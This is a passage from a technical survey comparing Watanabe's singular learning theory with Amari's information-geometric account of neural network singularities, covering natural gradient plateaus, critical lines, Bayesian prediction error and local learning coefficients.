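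In the Gaussian mixture, where the weight of each component can also vary, the speeds near the singularity grow even faster, like 1/u² and 1/u³. Such speeds seem alarming, but they come largely from the choice of coordinates. In 2018 Amari and colleagues replaced the length u and the share s by

τ = 4s(1 − s)u² and σ = 4s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)u³,

and kept the direction e of the difference between the input weights. With w for the average input weights and v for the total output weight, the network's function is approximately

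v φ(w·x) + (v/8) τ (e·x)² φ″(w·x) − (v/24) σ (e·x)³ φ‴(w·x).

Every parameter where the two-unit network reduces to this one-unit function has τ = σ = 0, whether the units coincide (u = 0) or one of them has zero output weight (s = 0 or 1). The new coordinates therefore collapse a singular region to one point. The group calls them blow-down coordinates because they do the reverse of the blow-ups in Watanabe's theory.

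In these coordinates, natural gradient descent moves at an ordinary speed. If the one-unit function is true, τ and σ both shrink like e^(−ηt), whereas ordinary gradient descent reduces τ only like 1/t. If the true function is different, the path passes through the collapsed point at a finite speed. Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari had obtained the exponential rate in 2008 for networks with one input, and the new coordinates extended the result to any number of inputs.

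The analysis is approximate. It assumes that w and v have settled at their best one-unit values, drops higher powers of u, and uses Gaussian inputs and a smooth activation function. The 2018 results do not apply to ReLU, which has no second derivative at its kink.

The matrix also takes a lot of memory and computation, since it has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. The group's adaptive method updates an estimate of the inverse during training, but Inoue, Park and Okada found in 2003 that it works well only if its two learning rates are in a suitable proportion. An approximation that needs less computation, due to Kurita and studied in detail by Ollivier, keeps one block of the matrix for each unit and sets the rest to zero. Amari and colleagues calculate that this still makes the weights move faster near a singularity.

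Practical versions often add a small constant to the matrix before inverting it, which weakens the effect. Tamamori (2026) used 0.001 in *Geometry of learning dynamics*. On the cone, that constant would reduce the speedup of the angle at ξ = 0.01 from 10,000 times to about 900 times.

Tamamori's experiment also shows that faster training with the natural gradient is weak evidence for a singularity. The model was a 50-unit memory that stored 100 patterns, and its Fisher matrix was very uneven but not singular. Ordinary descent still travelled 8.9 times the direct distance to the solution, while the natural gradient travelled about 1.0 times that distance.

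### With two outputs the attracting part disappears

The theory so far concerns networks with one output. In 2018, Amari and colleagues added a second output and found that the critical line no longer had an attracting part.

Each output produces its own error signal for the hidden units. At the best one-unit fit, the sum of these signals, each weighted by the unit's output weight to that output, is zero, but the individual signals need not be. Suppose the unit has weights 2 and 2 to the two outputs and is split into two copies. If both copies receive 1 and 1, the signals cancel in each copy as they did in the original. If one copy receives 2 and 0 and the other 0 and 2, each responds to only one output's errors, and the two copies move apart immediately. This can't happen with a single output, because every division is then proportional to the original weight.

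The divisions that preserve the proportions still give critical points, but random differences between the outputs move the weights off them. Petzka and Sminchisescu reached a similar conclusion in 2021 for networks with several outputs or layers. Their condition for a local minimum is that H is definite and another matrix is exactly zero, which they consider extremely unlikely in practice.

This seems to remove singularities as a serious obstacle for large networks, as Amari and colleagues conclude, but their own simulation does not fully support that conclusion. They trained networks with 1,000 inputs and two hidden units to imitate a network of the same size. With one output, the hidden units' input weights became nearly parallel during roughly the first 2,000 steps, and the loss had a plateau. With two outputs, the weights did not become more parallel, but the plateau was only a little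 milder.

Singular attraction therefore can't fully explain slow training. Amari and colleagues attribute the remaining plateau to saddle points where some second derivatives are close to zero, and cite work by Dauphin and others on how common saddles are in high dimensions. That is a reasonable guess, but the simulation didn't test it, because it tracked the loss and the weights rather than the second derivatives.

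### How often training meets the line

Fukumizu and Amari's theory gives the conditions under which a critical line can trap training, but not how often this happens. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured the frequency in small networks with two inputs, one output and one to five hidden units. They trained the networks to fit a complicated smooth function sampled at 10,000 points. For each network size they used between 100 and 1,600 random starts, with more for the larger networks, and followed gradient descent in continuous time on the full data set until it converged.

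Without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended on the attracting part of a critical line. In those runs, two units had identical input weights, and the final loss was exactly that of a smaller network. Training used all the data at every moment, so there was no sampling noise to move the weights to a part of the line where they could escape, and the temporary stop in Fukumizu and Amari's theory became permanent. After Martinelli and colleagues added biases to the units, almost no runs ended this way. This is plausibly because a bias adds a row and a column to H, which makes it less likely that all the eigenvalues have the same sign. Most practical networks have biases and more than one output, so exact trapping on these lines is probably rare.

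Training often slowed down for a related reason, however. Martinelli and colleagues found long channels that run parallel to the critical lines. Inside a channel, the input weights of two units approach each other while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The difference between two nearly equal units, multiplied by a very large number, approximates a derivative, so the pair tends to

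c φ(w·x) + (a·x) φ′(w·x),

where c is a number and a is a vector. No single unit can compute this function. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but each tenfold growth of the output weights makes the slope about a thousand times smaller.

They trained 4,420 networks, all with biases, on five kinds of target and found channels for every kind, more often when the target was rough. Some networks had three hidden layers, and channels appeared in all of them. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, and in one small example the best possible solution lay at the end of a channel. So a network on a long flat stretch with two nearly identical units is not necessarily stuck at a poor fit. In practice, training stops early in the channel because the loss becomes steeper in other directions until training with a fixed step size can make no further progress.

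Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, studied a whole training run on noisy data for a network with more units than it needed. The network had two tanh units without biases, and the target, 2 tanh(x), requires only one. They drew 100 inputs, used outputs either without noise or with noise of standard deviation 0.2, and ran two million steps of gradient descent. The weights first slowed down near a singular region, then moved close to the true function and stayed there for a while. With noisy data, the weights eventually moved to a solution that fitted the noise. The early part of training was almost the same with and without noise.

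Maleknia and Sato describe this as a path past two saddles to an attractor. They also prove that parameters giving the true function are almost never critical points of the noisy loss, so the second saddle is generally not one of them. By Fukumizu and Amari's argument, however, the best one-unit fit to the noisy data produces a critical line, and the function it gives should be close to the true one. That line is a natural candidate for the second slow stretch.

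All their runs reached the same final function, and they give a theorem that this should be expected when the noise is small or the data set is large. The proof is less convincing than the experiment. It assumes that the network's possible outputs form a smooth surface, but a one-unit target lies at a singularity of the two-unit model, where the set of outputs need not be smooth. The probability bound also requires the total size of the noise to stay below a fixed distance, but that size grows with the number of examples.

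Maleknia and Sato take the idea that training passes a series of saddles from *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias across Neural Network Architectures*, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. According to its title, this movement between saddles explains a bias toward simple solutions in several kinds of network. Maleknia and Sato also use the paper's result that two units with different initial weights cannot become identical in finite time. Gradient descent can therefore spend a long time near the parameters of a smaller network without reaching them exactly.

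## Where the two accounts agree and where they part

In Watanabe's theory, singularities help a large network predict almost as well as a small one, while Amari's group mostly studied them as an obstacle to training. Both groups analyzed some of the same models, so their calculations can be compared.

### When the truth is a singularity

The cone of the previous section has a version in any number of dimensions. The data are vectors with d + 2 components, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and their mean is

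ξ (1, cω) / √(1 + c²),

where ξ is the distance from the tip and ω is a point on the d-dimensional unit sphere. The model has d + 1 parameters. Amari and colleagues put the true mean at the tip and calculated the error of Bayesian prediction. Under a uniform prior on ξ and ω it is 1/(2n), whatever the value of d. Under the Jeffreys prior it is (d + 1)/(2n), as in a regular model with the same number of parameters.

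Watanabe's zeta function gives λ under both the uniform and Jeffreys priors. The KL divergence from the tip is ½ξ², so under the uniform prior the integral of |ξ|^(2z) has its pole at z = −1/2, and λ = 1/2. The Fisher determinant is proportional to ξ^(2d), because changing any of the d angles moves the mean by a distance proportional to ξ. The Jeffreys prior is therefore proportional to |ξ|^d, which changes the integrand to |ξ|^(2z+d) and gives λ = (d + 1)/2.

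With a positive prior, λ is at most half the parameter count, and the first result is within that limit. Watanabe had proved in 2000 that with the Jeffreys prior, λ is at least half the parameter count if the model can reproduce the source, and that it is exactly half for perceptrons. In the calculation for K hidden units, M inputs and N outputs, the coordinate α gave a ratio of KN/2. The Jeffreys prior adds K(M + 1) powers of α, which raises the ratio to K(M + N + 1)/2. The earlier 60-parameter example network has λ = 30 with this prior, compared with at most 13.5 with a positive one.

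Maximum likelihood uses no prior, and its error on the cone grows with d. As in the one-unit network, each direction ω has a Gaussian variable Y(ω), and the estimate uses the direction with the largest Y(ω)². The error is the average of that maximum divided by 2n. For large d this is approximately c²d/(1 + c²), again divided by 2n. With c = 1, Amari and colleagues' formulas give these errors, in units of 1/(2n):

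| Method | d = 1 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.5 | about 59 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 2 | 101 |

In perceptrons, the maximum can also grow with the sample size. Fukumizu's 2003 log n result for the likelihood ratio extends Hartigan's approach to Gaussian mixtures, which was to look for directions whose fits to the noise are almost independent. The largest of m independent squared Gaussians is about 2 log m, so log n such directions give the log log n growth found for mixtures. Growth like log n requires the number of directions to rise as a power of n.

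A Bayesian learner averages over these fits instead of picking the one that happens to match the data best, and its error stays at λ/n. But some of the contrast may come from the assumption in Watanabe's theorem that the weights lie in a bounded region. This bound limits how sharply a hidden unit can respond, and so how many unrelated fits it can produce.

Amari and colleagues called the uniform-prior result surprising, since it seems to rule out overfitting in a model of any size, and they warned against taking it at face value. A prior that is smooth in the weights is not smooth in behaviour space, where infinitely many parameters map to the singular point and the density there becomes infinite. On a cone with d = 9 and ξ between −1 and 1, the uniform prior puts a tenth of its probability within 0.1 of the tip, while the Jeffreys prior puts one part in ten billion there. The uniform prior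 therefore strongly favours the smaller model, which is the true model in this calculation.

Watanabe drew a more practical conclusion from the same mathematics. A positive prior suits prediction but is less suitable for identifying the true model, because the network size it favours depends on the number of examples. The Jeffreys prior may find the true size with higher probability if the model contains the truth, but without the gain in prediction. The two groups agree on the calculation but disagree about whether favouring small models is a benefit or a hazard. Which view is more useful depends on what happens when the favoured small model is slightly wrong.

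### When the truth is close to a singularity

Watanabe and Amari took up this case together, with the model

y = a (b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) + ε,

where the e_j are fixed functions, uncorrelated and with mean square 1. The singularities are at a = 0 and at b = 0, where the function is zero. The true parameters are a₀/√n and b₀, so the truth approaches the singularities as the sample grows, and its KL divergence from them is a₀²‖b₀‖²/(2n). Without this scaling, a truth at any fixed distance would eventually look regular. Write r for |a₀|‖b₀‖, the size of the true function in units of 1/√n.

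They write the prediction error as λ/(2n), so their λ is twice the usual learning coefficient. It equals 1 at r = 0 and tends to N as r grows. In between, it depends on N:

- For N = 2, the error exceeds the regular value N/(2n) once r passes 2.8.
- For N = 3, it does so only between r = 3.8 and r = 6.8.
- For N = 4, 5 and 6, it never does.

For large r the expansion is

λ ≈ N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/r².

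The correction raises the error for N = 2, vanishes for N = 3 and lowers the error for N of 4 or more. Watanabe and Amari conclude that singularities always help when N is at least 4. For N above 6, their evidence is this expansion, which applies only to large r.

Suppose N = 2 and the true function has a fixed size of 0.1. Then r = 0.1√n, which reaches 2.8 at n = 784. The singular model predicts better than a regular one up to that point and slightly worse afterwards. The expansion gives an excess error of 2% at n = 2,500 and 0.5% at n = 10,000. This increase is small compared with the gain near r = 0, where the singular model's error is half the regular model's.

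The dependence on N is easiest to explain by setting w_j = ab_j, which turns the model into ordinary linear regression on N functions. The possible predictions stay the same, but the prior changes. A prior that is smooth in a and b gives w a density that rises like 1/‖w‖^(N−1) near zero, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that a suitable pull of this kind lowers the total error when estimating three or more means at once. The pull here is somewhat stronger than the best one, so the gain at large r starts at N = 4. Watanabe and Amari suggest deliberately using this effect by writing a linear model with four or more terms in the product form.

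Their calculation also affects AIC, which relies on the training error lying as far below the true distribution's error as the prediction error lies above it. This symmetry holds in regular models but fails near a singularity. For N = 6 and r = 5, the expansions put the prediction error 5.4/(2n) above the true distribution's error and the training error 5/(2n) below it.

Choosing a model by free energy goes wrong in a different way. For any fixed r, the probability of selecting the model y = 0 approaches one as n grows, because the larger model's improvement in fit stays bounded while its penalty grows like ½ log n. Yet at N = 6 and r = 5, the zero model has an error of 25/(2n), almost five times that of the larger model.

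### Posterior and training path

In both accounts, a network goes through stages during learning in which it acts like a smaller network. In Watanabe's account, it moves through these stages as the number of examples grows, and in Amari's, as training continues, even if the data set never changes. This similarity does not show that they are the same process.

The obvious objection is that gradient descent does not sample a posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect such a method to prefer singular solutions. It also says that Watanabe's theory concerns the average loss over the data distribution as the sample size n goes to infinity, whereas training follows the loss on one fixed sample. Researchers have shown that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a random batch of examples at each step)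 converges to singular solutions in some models with quadratic parameters, but those are special cases.

One reply is that SGD does approximately sample a posterior, with a temperature that depends on the learning rate and the batch size. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), this requires small steps and batches, gradient noise whose covariance varies slowly with the parameters, and noise that is either equally strong in every direction or has settled to a fixed value.

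These conditions are least plausible at a singularity. In the one-unit network, the gradient for the input weight contains the factor v, so its noise variance is proportional to v² and is zero at v = 0. The noise covariance therefore changes most, in relative terms, where the theory assumes it is steady. The argument also does not cover full-batch gradient descent, which is the zero-temperature limit.

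Changing the optimiser, for example to natural gradient descent, can change the length of a plateau but does not change the posterior. So no property of the posterior alone, including λ, can determine how long training stays near a smaller network. At most, such a property could predict which smaller networks training visits, and in what order.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of that weaker claim. It studies a network that compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to a point in the plane, and good solutions place these points at the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.06874 and a learning coefficient of 7. A hexagon represents all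 six, with a loss of 0.04819 and a learning coefficient of 8.5. The coefficients differ by 1.5 because the pentagon leaves free three parameters that the hexagon fixes.

The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. In sampling, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, each flat stretch matched one of the critical points they had classified, and the estimated coefficient rose as the loss fell. But they never saw training move from pentagon to hexagon.

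Instead, some runs went from the plain pentagon to a pentagon that outputs a constant guess for the ignored input. This solution has the same coefficient as the hexagon, 8.5, and a higher loss, 0.06180, so by the leading terms of the free energy, the posterior should put more weight on the hexagon at every sample size. Chen and colleagues state that the two kinds of transition need not be related, since the posterior can jump between two regions that a barrier may separate. They hypothesize that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but not the reverse. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they observed and is inconclusive for two.

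In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a language model with about three million parameters and a smaller transformer trained on regression problems. They estimated the local learning coefficient throughout training and divided training into stages at the points where its curve was flat. Most stages coincided with a recognisable change in the network. The language model learned which word fragments tend to follow one another, then learned longer common phrases, and then formed a circuit that continues patterns from earlier in the text. Similar divisions appeared with other random seeds. In the regression model, the boundaries were less clear in statistics based on second derivatives.

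This is good evidence that the estimate responds to changes inside the network, but weaker evidence about posteriors. The coefficient is defined at a local minimum, and Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator to points along the training path that need not be minima, where Cai's warning about slopes applies. They call the Bayesian process an analogy that motivated their method and leave its general connection to training unexplained. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also describes the link to SGD as conjectural. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defines a separate local Bayesian model around each point on the training path and uses the posterior as a measuring instrument, without needing to claim that training samples from it.

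In *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), a survey for mathematicians, Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the Bayesian geometry predicts what gradient descent selects. Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, where training from small weights passes one saddle after another and exact solutions are known. The task is to prove or refute that a suitable version of λ rises at each saddle as the loss falls.

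The local learning coefficient still lacks a definition at saddles. At the saddle x² − y², about half of nearby points have a lower loss, so the volume that defines the coefficient does not shrink to zero. Levine's candidate definition counts only points whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For x² − y², the area of that set shrinks like ε log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. Amari's plateaus occur near saddles and critical lines, so connecting the two accounts requires a definition of this kind.

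### A link through the Fisher matrix

*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) compares the two geometries directly, without considering training. It assumes that the KL divergence grows like c t^(2k) along a straight path from a true parameter in direction u, where t is the distance travelled and k is a whole number. The direction then contributes 1/(2k) to λ. A regular direction has k = 1. If k is 2 or more, the Fisher information in that direction, uᵀGu, vanishes like t^(2(k−1)) as t approaches zero. One could then read part of Watanabe's coefficient from the Fisher matrix without resolving the singularity.

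The proof expands the log ratio of the model's density to the true density. If the leading term is A(x)t^k, the KL divergence is half the mean square of that term, ½E[A²]t^(2k). The Fisher information is the mean square of the term's derivative with respect to t, k²E[A²]t^(2(k−1)).

We can check the case k = 2 with a mixture of two Gaussians. Let the components have weights v and 1 − v and centres a distance u apart, with the overall mean fixed at zero, and suppose the true distribution is a single Gaussian. For small u, the log ratio is approximately ½v(1 − v)u²(x² − 1). The mean square of x² − 1 is 2, so the KL divergence is ¼v²(1 − v)²u⁴. Differentiating the log ratio with respect to u, squaring and averaging gives a Fisher information of 2v²(1 − v)²u². The powers of u are 4 and 2, as the theorem requires. The prior probability of a KL divergence below ε is proportional to ε^(1/4), so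 the contribution to λ is 1/4. If the mean is also free, it adds the usual 1/2, for a total of 3/4, compared with 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

Deriving λ from the decay rate requires the true parameter set to be smooth near the point, with only one degenerate direction across it. The one-unit network fails the smoothness condition at the origin, where two lines cross. Along the diagonal v = w = t, its function is about t²x, which suggests a contribution of 1/4, but the correct λ is 1/2. Shirodkar treats crossings separately, by finding the order for each of the smooth pieces that meet.

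The result equals the full λ only if the order k also stays the same along the true parameter set. For example, if a Gaussian in the plane has mean (u³, ua) and the true mean is zero, the true parameter set is the line u = 0. At a = 0 the KL divergence rises like u⁶, which suggests a λ of 1/6. At every other a it rises like u², and the full λ is 1/2. Shirodkar gives a counterexample with the same two values, 1/6 and 1/2.

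Symmetry can also keep the predicted rate from showing up in the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. If the mixture's common variance is free, changing it alters the log density by a multiple of the same x² − 1, which can cancel the effect of moving in direction u. Then no eigenvalue decays at the predicted rate, although the information in direction u still does.

The method works well on controlled paths. For a linear network with a true contribution of 0.25, Shirodkar estimated 0.253 from the measured slope. The method is harder to apply to real training because software usually measures the covariance of the loss gradients, which shrinks as the fit improves. The measurements can then follow a clean power law with the wrong exponent.

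Shirodkar motivates the theorem with the claim that information geometry is "silent about the singular set", since it assumes an invertible Fisher matrix. That is fair to the standard constructions, which need the inverse, but not to Amari's group. The 2006 survey devotes most of its length to the singular set, and its section on mixtures gives the Fisher matrix near u = 0, with 2v²(1 − v)²u² as the leading entry. This is the k = 2 rate, published twenty years before the theorem. The survey lacks the general rule and its connection to λ.

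*Dead Directions* also equates the set where the Fisher matrix is singular with the true parameter set. The difference between these sets matters for training, because a plateau usually forms near a smaller network whose KL divergence from the true distribution is not zero. The theorem can still describe how the Fisher matrix decays there if the smaller network's distribution replaces the true one, but the resulting number is not the λ of the learning problem.

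Watanabe uses blow-ups to make a volume easy to calculate, while Amari uses a blow-down, which runs in the opposite direction, to keep the speed of natural gradient descent finite. The two methods also differ in what happens to the prior. When the KL divergence is a²b², the blow-down w = ab turns it into the regular function w². The original model's singularity can no longer be detected from the KL divergence, but it still affects the prior on w. If a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, the density of w is ½ log(1/|w|), which is infinite at zero. Its logarithm accounts for m = 2 in Watanabe's formula. Anyone who blows down a model and then chooses a new, smooth prior for w gets the regular theory's answer, with m = 1.
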